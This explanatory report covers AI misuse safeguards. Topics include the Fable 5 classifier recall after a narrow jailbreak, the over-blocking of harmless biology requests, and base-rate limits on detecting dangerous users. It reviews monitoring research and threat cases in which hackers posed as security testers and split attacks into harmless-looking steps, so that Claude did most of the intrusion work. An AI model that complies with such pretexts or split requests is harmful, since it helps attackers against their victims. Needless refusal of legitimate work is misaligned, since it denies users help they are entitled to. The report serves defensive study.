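Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means covertly training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

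Before launch, a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, calls to Washington about the finding directly preceded a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

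The letter arrived on the afternoon of June 12. It cited national security and barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

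Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so new releases would essentially halt if one were enough to justify a recall. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they follow a transparent legal process.

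Anthropic argued on technical grounds that the bypass had not given access to anything dangerous. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the Amazon researchers got past the classifiers but obtained only help they could have found elsewhere.

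This could happen because Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier is then likely to yield harmless material.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this explanation. It also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

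Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers one technique Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one. The change also made the system flag harmless coding requests more often.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce.

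The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first criterion. Outsiders could check such a score if the scale were published and they could see the evidence behind the score.

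### Wrongful refusals

Fable 5's users complained about blocked requests from the start. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, acknowledged that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Fable 5 also limited certain work on building advanced language models without switching users to Opus 4.8 or notifying them. Anthropic later said it had made the wrong trade-off with invisible safeguards and moved toward visible switching, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*. Hidden limits may slow attackers who would otherwise learn from each block, but they also keep honest users from noticing and reporting mistakes.

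The problem was worst in biology because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to a weaker model after the change. If the new classifier catches dangerous requests as well as the old one did, roughly six in seven of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

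Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

Comparison with Fable 5 suggests that the earlier classifiers' refusal rates were low partly because their rules were narrow. The 2026 classifiers refused 0.05 percent of traffic to Sonnet 4.5, but they covered only CBRN weapons. Fable 5's classifiers, which had broader coverage and a larger safety margin, intervened in up to 5 percent of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one session can contain many requests.

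Sending a request to a weaker model annoys users less than refusing it, so a company can set stricter thresholds. But an attacker may get an answer too. By August, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and cannot help a malicious user as much. Using a fallback withholds the extra help that the best model could give, but the fallback model may give more help with each new version.

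### What classifiers leave open

Classifiers that block answers cover only a few topics. Anthropic's earlier models had them for a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Claude Opus 4.6 had none that blocked cybersecurity requests. For most other prohibited uses, companies rely more on the model's own refusals and on reviewing accounts afterward. These priorities are reasonable, because wrongly blocking a question denies the user legitimate help and most misuse could not kill thousands of people.

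Companies deliberately leave some gaps within the covered topics, permitting textbook science and much dual-use biology because doctors, students and researchers need it. Other gaps are accidental. AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests directly, without a jailbreak, even in categories their safeguards were supposed to cover.

### Why a block raises the cost without proving safety

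A classifier can force an attacker to make many attempts, which the company can detect. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to find one high-risk jailbreak in Anthropic's final 2026 system. A criminal who tried that on one account would probably trigger so many blocks that investigators would notice. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining universal jailbreak slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop the attacker before large-scale use, so it keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even for business customers.

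Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32 percent under one jailbreak technique and 49 percent under another. An amateur who cannot spot the errors might waste months on bad advice. But defenders cannot count on this loss of accuracy, because AISI's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

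Most of the work of finding a jailbreak also has to be done only once, and the attacker can then pass the jailbreak on to someone with less skill. Even the 100 hours that red-teamers needed to break the exchange classifier come to two and a half working weeks for one person. An impatient amateur might give up before then, but that much work is trivial for a state weapons program.

Repeated attempts generally help attackers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, found that sophisticated attackers got past models' safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That result is for prompt injection, a related kind of attack, rather than for weapons classifiers. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7 percent chance of success, and at least one of 50 attempts would have succeeded 97 percent of the time.

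The tests represent some attackers better than others. Sharma and colleagues designed theirs around an amateur who needs reliable answers to nearly every question. A team of trained biologists might need help with only two or three difficult steps and could check the answers, so a narrow jailbreak could be enough. Anthropic now cites well-resourced actors as one reason Fable 5 blocks more biology requests than earlier models did.

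A failed search for a jailbreak shows only that those testers did not find one with the time and tools they had. AISI expects strong safeguards only to delay misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls over time and some developers will not protect their models well. Governments and companies could use the delay to prepare for when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

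## Finding a few dangerous users among hundreds of millions

A classifier can block a dangerous answer without anyone learning who asked for it. To stop that person from trying again, the company has to identify its dangerous users. Because these users are so rare, almost everyone the company suspects will turn out to be harmless, even if its detector is very accurate.

### The base-rate problem

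Three numbers determine how many flagged users are really dangerous. One is the base rate, p. The other two describe the detector: the share of dangerous users it catches, s, and the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, f. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, combines them:

dangerous share of flagged users = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users and 100 of them are seriously working toward a catastrophe. Nobody knows the real number of such users. Suppose also that the service's detector catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 95 dangerous users and about 1.2 million harmless ones, so about 1 in 12,600 flagged users would be dangerous.

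This result is poor even though the detector is good. A flag makes a user about 950 times as likely to be dangerous, but only 1 in 12 million users is dangerous to begin with. Catching all 100 dangerous users instead of 95 would barely change the odds that a flagged user is dangerous. Cutting false positives to a tenth would improve those odds about tenfold, so most of the gain has to come from reducing false positives.

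The usual remedy is a follow-up check on the people the detector flagged. Suppose this check catches 90 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, about 86 dangerous users and 1,200 harmless ones remain. A team of investigators could review them all.

| Group | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Chance that a member is dangerous |
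|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 12 million |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | 1.2 million | 1 in 12,600 |
| Still flagged after an independent check | 86 | 1,200 | 1 in 15 |
| Still flagged if the check repeats 1 percent of the detector's false positives | 86 | 12,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Still flagged if the check repeats all of them | 86 | 1.2 million | 1 in 14,000 |

The check removes 99.9 percent of the false positives only if its errors are independent of the detector's. They probably aren't, because a virologist's questions look alarming to almost any software. If the check wrongly flags everyone the detector wrongly flagged, it clears none of the harmless users but still clears nine or ten dangerous ones by mistake, which is worse than having no check.

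Checks are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. Confirming that the virologist works at a university hospital gives the company information that rereading the chat does not. Anthropic's probe and classifier tend to make different mistakes, but both use the same exchange as evidence.

The 0.1 percent in the example is also optimistic compared with some published results. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the AI company Reflection AI that looks for signs of hacking. It caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5 percent of harmless records of an AI agent's work. A separate language model reading the text caught 72.7 percent. Those rates apply to records, not people, but a detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of 1.2 billion users would flag 60 million.

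A detector's errors also add up across a user's conversations. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations, and each user has 100 conversations a year, about 9.5 percent of harmless users will get at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. A company that investigated everyone flagged even once would investigate 114 million people.

### The argument over data mining for terrorists

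The US government faced the same problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when it considered searching large databases of personal records for signs of terrorist plots. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, Jonas and Harper (2006) argued that this could not work. Jonas was a data scientist at IBM, and Harper was a policy analyst at a libertarian think tank.

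Their main objection was that software had too few examples to learn from. Retailers can study millions of purchases, and credit card companies see thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happened only once or twice every few years, and each was planned differently. Without a pattern to learn, software could only look for unusual behavior, and a terrorist could evade it by behaving normally.

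Medical screening illustrates the false-positive problem. If a test is right 99 percent of the time and the disease affects one person in a thousand, screening 300 million Americans would correctly identify 297,000 sick people but also send nearly three million healthy people for biopsies.

Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched his records for people with characteristics, including religion and ethnicity, that he thought suggested ties to terrorism. He listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were among the 19 hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure, because more than 99 percent of the list was wrong even though the attackers were already known. With the help of hindsight, Asher had still narrowed the field enormously, since a person on his list was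 more than 60,000 times as likely to be a hijacker as a random American, but the list was a terrible basis for accusing anyone.

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) came to a similar conclusion, calling automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The report explained that fraud detection works because it uses highly structured data and improves through constant use, whereas too little was known about which patterns to look for in terrorism. The Cato Institute, which had published Jonas and Harper's paper, reported that JASON, a group that advises the US Defense Department, had also said that nobody can validate a model that predicts rare events that have not yet occurred.

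In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007), who ran a research center on technology and security policy, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee. Taipale accepted that a test with 99.9 percent accuracy, applied to 300 million people including 3,000 terrorists, would flag about 300,000 innocent people and miss three terrorists. But Taipale argued that real systems screen in stages. They start with a group in which terrorists are more common than in the whole population, screen it with little effort, and collect more data only about those who remain. Investigators can then follow links from a confirmed suspect to associates whom the earlier screening missed.

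Taipale also argued that software has examples to learn from, even though attacks are rare. The steps toward an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, are more common, and software can learn to spot each one. Testers posing as terrorists can supply further examples. Taipale conceded that only more research could show whether the drawbacks of such a system would be acceptable.

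### What changes when the detector reads the request

An AI company has better evidence than the agencies had. The agencies' databases held traces that a plot might leave, such as a plane ticket or a phone call, but millions of harmless people leave the same traces. A chat may contain the plot itself. Very few harmless people ask how to spread a disease through a city. Some of those who do are novelists, and their other messages will probably make that clear.

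Jonas and Harper thought pattern searches might be useful if investigators first narrowed them to data known to contain a lot of real terrorist information. Nobody has shown that blocked biology requests meet that standard, but a user the biology classifier has blocked 20 times is better to investigate than a random customer.

The shortage of examples is also less serious than it was. Anthropic generates training examples from written rules, and red-teamers produce thousands of realistic attempts, much as Taipale had proposed. But JASON's objection still stands, because a company can measure what share of its own testers it catches but not what share of real plotters.

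Jonas and Harper preferred instead to start with known suspects and follow their connections. The CIA had linked two of the 9/11 hijackers to al-Qaeda before the attacks. Both lived in San Diego and got California driver's licenses in their real names, and one was in the phone book. AI companies already do some of this. In 2024, for example, OpenAI banned hacking groups that Microsoft was already tracking.

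So the old argument is strong against software that infers people's intentions from their nationality or login times, but much weaker against software that detects explicit requests for help with mass murder. But the software can analyze only what users type, and a careful plotter has no reason to reveal their purpose.

### Harmless requests, dangerous projects

In January 2025 an attacker blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. Among other questions, the attacker had asked ChatGPT whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which someone planning a party might also ask (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*). Large projects consist mostly of ordinary tasks, and researchers have shown that users can get substantial help with a forbidden project by splitting it into harmless-looking requests.

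Brown and colleagues tested how well a detector can recognize such pieces. They took questions that safety-trained models refuse and similar ones that models answer, divided both into smaller questions, and had a classifier guess which group each came from. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the open classifier Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the pieces and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of these same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but the pieces remained harder to recognize than jailbreaks.

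They then judged whole simulated users, each with a history of 10 to 400 requests. The classifier scored every request and kept up to 30 of the most suspicious ones, and a language model read these together and decided whether the user was dangerous. If the classifier had kept the latest requests instead, a long run of ordinary questions would have pushed out the early evidence.

The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large language model as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the small trained classifier. Connecting the pieces seems to require a fairly capable model, which costs more to run.

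The user-level method helped most when harmful requests were rare. When one request in 1,000 was harmful and the detectors had to catch 90 percent of the attacks, only 0.3 percent of the flags on single requests were correct, compared with 14 percent for the user-level method. About six in seven of the user-level flags were still wrong, even though attackers were far more common in the test than they would be on a real service. Brown and colleagues concluded that splitting up a task can still often defeat this kind of detector.

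*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests sound. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack would need. A language model then reads the AI's answers in every session and records which components they supplied. The system keeps a running record for each user and flags anyone who has obtained enough components. Harmless sessions add nothing to the record, so they cannot dilute the evidence.

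In a test of 336 cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6 percent of the attackers. Reading each user's 20 most suspicious messages together caught 72 percent, and counting components caught 75 percent. But the system can recognize only plans that the experts have thought of, so it may miss a novel weapon.

About 95 percent of Magnet's flags were correct in testing, but that figure depends almost entirely on half of the test's users being attackers. Magnet's published rates match a test set of 168 attackers and 168 harmless users, in which it wrongly flagged six harmless users, or 3.6 percent. Among 1.2 billion users, the same error rate would produce 43 million false positives.

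### Linking accounts, and flagging in time

Both of these methods assume that an attacker uses one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that instead looks for related activity across many accounts. It scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one operation. The language model reads only a small part of the traffic, so there is almost no delay for about 99 percent of it.

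The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in ordinary traffic. With 10 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linked system caught 81 to 87 percent of campaigns and wrongly blocked something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which judged conversations one at a time, caught 75 percent with a similar error rate. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the linked system caught 66 percent and the standard monitor 55 percent, and both wrongly blocked something in about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations.

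Linking therefore helps, but performance fell as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers say the advantage narrows when there is a great deal of it. On a real service, harmless conversations might outnumber those of someone plotting a catastrophe by many millions to one. The method also works only when an operation is large enough to leave related traces in several places. Someone who asks a few good questions from a single account might never leave enough traces to form a suspicious group.

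A flag also has to come at the right time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this in October with about 6,200 synthetic records of AI agents. For each harmful record, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. An earlier flag interrupts a user who may have done nothing wrong, and a later one can't prevent the harm.

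Researchers compared 17 monitor setups, allowing each to flag up to 10 percent of harmless records. On tasks divided into innocent-looking steps, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 percent of harmful records, while one that saw the whole conversation caught 96 percent. But the whole-conversation monitor raised its first flag within the window that counted as well timed only 17 percent of the time, and the best setup did so only 50 percent of the time. Nearly all of the mistimed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

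Early flags are a serious problem for software that blocks users automatically, but less of one for a team looking for people planning harm, because an investigator would much rather examine a suspicious project in its second week than after it has succeeded. Most of the monitors that focused on the agent's actions also flagged 28 to 48 percent of the records in which the AI refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors, since no harm followed. A trust-and-safety team might still want some of them, because a request for a weapon is informative even if the AI refuses it.

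The benchmark has limits. It scores single records, so it doesn't measure how well a company would recognize a project spread over months. One AI model wrote nearly all the material, and other models decided where each harmful window began. Two models that labeled the same 40 records chose exactly the same starting point only about two-thirds of the time.

### Identity, stored data and reviewers

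Account-level monitoring works only if the company can recognize the same person across sessions. Users can open new accounts, but Brown and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that each new account takes effort, may require another payment method and can leave detectable traces. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to open.

The company also needs a record of the user's earlier activity. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, but a biological project could take many months. Unless the company stores suspicion scores or summaries for longer, evidence from January will be gone by March. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their requests and answers, so there is little or no history to examine.

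Finally, people have to review the flags. If each of the 1.2 million false positives in the illustrative example took 10 minutes to review, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about a year for 100 people. If the detector produced that many flags every week, the company would need 5,000 reviewers.

Hiring more reviewers would solve only part of the problem. A reviewer who handled 48 of those cases a day would see a dangerous user about once a year, and after thousands of harmless students and novelists, might well dismiss that one. If an independent follow-up check screened the cases first, the same reviewer would see about three dangerous users a day and could spend hours on each case.

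In biology, reviewers also need to distinguish vaccine research from weapons work. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers in 2018, but no AI company could quickly hire thousands of people with the training to do this.

The number of reviewers therefore limits how sensitive a detector can be. Pramod and colleagues account for this by fixing the number of false positives a company can handle, then looking for the monitor that catches the most misuse within that limit. A team that could investigate 10,000 accounts out of 1.2 billion would need a detector that wrongly flagged no more than one harmless user in 120,000. At the benchmark's allowed false-positive rate of 10 percent, the team would have 120 million accounts to investigate.

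A company can at least rank the flags and start with the worst. That works well if the dangerous users look the most dangerous. An amateur who asks outright how to make a weapon will be near the top of the list, but a trained scientist who asks only for help with difficult steps may be far down it, below thousands of curious teenagers.

### What the monitoring costs everyone else

Reading what people write makes detection more accurate but also more intrusive. A false positive can mean that a stranger reads an innocent person's conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, so a chat history can reveal far more than the travel and phone records that worried critics in 2006.

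Keeping such records longer would help investigators piece together a plot that develops slowly, but it would also make a leak more damaging. Jonas and Harper warned that large collections of personal data attract both hackers and dishonest insiders.

Supporters of automated screening reply that it can protect privacy by sparing most people from human review. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, suggested that accurate prediction could reduce the number of citizens subject to more invasive monitoring. Taipale made a similar argument for screening in stages, in which an automated check that takes few resources rules out most people and nobody looks at them further. In the illustrative example, if software ran the follow-up check and its errors were independent, investigators would not need to read the chats of nearly 1.2 million harmless people.

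This defense depends on how flags are used, and Taipale wanted them to start further investigation, never to trigger serious penalties automatically. An AI company that banned accounts based only on a classifier's flag would break that rule, and with odds of only 1 in 12,600 that a flagged user is dangerous, almost everyone it banned would be innocent.

AI companies look for dangerous users by studying summaries of conversations. Software describes each conversation in a sentence or two, leaves out personal details and clusters similar descriptions, so that staff can look for suspicious clusters without opening individual chats. Anthropic's system, Clio, has grouped millions of conversation snippets this way and can expose coordinated abuse. But Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that the published account of Clio gave no figures for how well it detects abuse and did not cover monitoring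 of individual users.

Summaries protect privacy best when each group contains many people, so they are well suited to finding spam networks and scams. A lone plotter may resemble too few other users to form a group, or may go unnoticed in a large group of biology students. Removing names does not guarantee anonymity, since the National Research Council found no way to make personal information in databases fully anonymous. When a summary points to a possible attack, an investigator still has to open the conversations and find out whose they are.

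## What the published threat reports show about state and criminal users

Investigators at AI companies publish part of what they find in users' conversations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have described state hackers, criminals and propagandists who used AI models. A few cases include enough detail to compare what the users achieved before a ban with what the ban stopped.

### How an investigation runs

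Some investigations begin with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, alerted the company to a propaganda network in the Central African Republic. Investigators reviewed the Claude account behind the network and found a Russian speaker using it to produce daily material for a local radio station, with instructions to favor Russia and criticize France. They attributed the work to a Wagner influence branch that had probably come under the control of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, in 2023. Anthropic then removed the account and built automated detectors for similar behavior.

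Other leads come from inside the company. One investigation began in May 2026 after a classifier blocked a request about virus research. Analysts looking specifically for weapons development found several other cases.

Investigators rely heavily on what users reveal about themselves when working out who is behind an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm but wrote in the form of Chinese used on the mainland, mostly during mainland business hours. Some workers at Cambodian scam centers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

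Technical traces help too. About 70 news websites in some 20 languages appeared independent but used the same hosting. Anthropic connected them all to a single Claude account and traced them to a French advertising agency.

Companies say they have "disrupted" an operation once they have cut off its access. In its weapons cases, Anthropic uses the word to mean that it banned every account it could link to the people involved. These bans can only shut down the part of an operation that depended on Claude, although Anthropic says they shut down the whole operation. In Mali, for example, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the system further, but the agency was already running it on its own computers with other AI models.

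The company may then share its findings. Anthropic discovered a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps full of AI personas, which had talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It gave Apple and Google the studio's publisher identities and details of how the apps evaded store reviews, and it informed the other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

An AI company can catch a propaganda campaign while its operators are still writing the material, whereas a social network usually sees it only after publication. But the AI company cannot see what happens to the material once it is posted, so its investigators have to search public posts and consult other companies to learn whether anyone paid attention.

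### What the companies found between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's early findings were reassuring. In its first disclosure, in 2024, it reported that its models gave state hackers only incremental help. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks, and it still saw malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, without gaining new ways to attack.

A case from early 2026 shows that a refusal may do little to stop a large organization. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The person also had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the organization's own computers. OpenAI learned about this much larger program only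 because the person used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

Propagandists often gained little from the models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who wrote posts against American data centers and tariffs. Most of the posts drew almost no response. In another operation, AI-written posts from the same batch got anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands. The posting account's popularity seems to have mattered more than the text.

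In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift among attackers toward "industrial-scale application" of AI. Google had also found criminals with a zero-day exploit, which attacks a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and believed they had developed it with AI. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the discovery may have prevented this. The criminals' own mistakes probably also helped, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

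Google did not believe the criminals had used its Gemini model to develop the zero-day exploit, according to a Fortune item in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google also thought Claude Mythos unlikely. If Google was right about Gemini, its staff could not have seen the conversations in which the attackers developed the exploit, so they must have found it by studying the attackers.

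By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations in its latest set of cases. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had AI agents searching for flaws in security products and network equipment even while its members were away. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month.

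Change over time only partly explains the contrast with OpenAI's finding, because Anthropic detected its first largely automated campaign in mid-September 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI wrote about old playbooks. The companies were also describing different users, and many of OpenAI's cases involved propaganda or scams, which succeed only if they reach and persuade people.

The two findings are also compatible. Anthropic calls the attacks in its 2026 cases familiar because most began with stolen passwords, unpatched equipment or deceptive messages. The main change was how much work one person could hand to a model.

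### The Chinese espionage campaign (GTG-1002)

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the prefix Anthropic gives to the malicious users it tracks.

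The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, building an attack and exploring the victim's systems, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining did not work.

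Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 but does not say when it began. Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they found them, so the group may have kept working for some of that time through accounts that investigators had not yet found. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and in at least one, Claude searched a technology company's databases for proprietary information.

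The bans ended the group's use of those accounts, but probably not its access to every victim. Anthropic found signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams, who might not need Claude to use it, so Anthropic's warnings probably helped those victims more than the bans did.

Many security researchers were skeptical when Anthropic published the case in November. *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) reports that Dan Tentler, a specialist in security breaches, doubted that attackers could get so much cooperation from models that often refuse or mislead everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, told the same outlet that the hackers "aren't inventing something new", and the tools they used were common. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few of the attacks had succeeded.

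Other critics objected that nobody could check the account. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, traces that defenders can look for in their own systems. Anthropic had published none, and BleepingComputer got no answer to its technical questions. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people seeking "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He was accusing them of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would favor them.

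The missing indicators were a real weakness. Anthropic had good evidence of automation, since requests arrived at several operations per second, but outsiders cannot check its estimate that the campaign was 80 to 90 percent automated. The low success rate is a weaker objection, because an attack that takes a few minutes of a person's time may be worth trying even if it usually fails. Much of the criticism also concerned how autonomous and important the campaign was, rather than whether Anthropic had caught a group of hackers.

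### The Russian espionage group (GTG-20006)

Outside evidence is much better for GTG-20006. On July 31, 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft (2026) described the same group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi networks. Microsoft attributed the attacks to part of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments say belongs to the SVR. The two accounts are not fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. Microsoft did examine the malware directly, however, and the tidy explanatory comments in one program suggested that AI might have helped write it.

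The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It also hacked at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then redirected guests to servers set up to install spyware on their devices.

People chose each of the group's targets, but AI agents monitored whether security products recognized its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Defenders normally gain time when they learn to recognize a tool, because the attackers have to build a new one. Anthropic warns that this kind of automation could, at least in theory, take away that advantage.

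Before Anthropic stopped it, the group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete developer kit for a drone's vision system. It took mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government agency.

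Anthropic does not say how it found the group or when the group first used Claude. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May, and says the intrusions were ongoing at the end of July. Those dates cover all the AI use Microsoft observed, not just Claude. Still, given the range of work Anthropic describes, the group had probably used Claude for weeks, and possibly months.

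The ban cut off the group's access to the model that had been rewriting its malicious software, at least until the group could switch to another. It did not recover any stolen files or remove the group from the hotel networks. Microsoft's instructions for detecting the software probably did more to help with the removal.

### The ShinyHunters affiliates (GTG-50014)

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. Anthropic suspected several sets of users of being affiliates and tracks them together as GTG-50014. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

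The affiliates also stole access to AI. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model. With one stolen key, an attacker used Claude for about three weeks, compromised a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The key's owner was liable for the charges, and the attacker's requests looked like the owner's.

Stolen keys are a serious problem for account-level monitoring, which assumes that an account's history belongs to one customer. Investigators can look for a sudden change in behavior, but a large business may send such varied requests that the thief's do not stand out.

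These attackers can do a lot of damage in much less than three weeks. One intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so even an alert within a day would have come too late. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

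The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

Anthropic banned the affiliates' accounts and worked with the authorities, other companies and the victims. But banning an attacker's own account does not disable a stolen key. Someone has to cancel the key, and the thief may have others. The criminals also kept the data they had copied, so they could keep demanding money for it after losing access to Claude.

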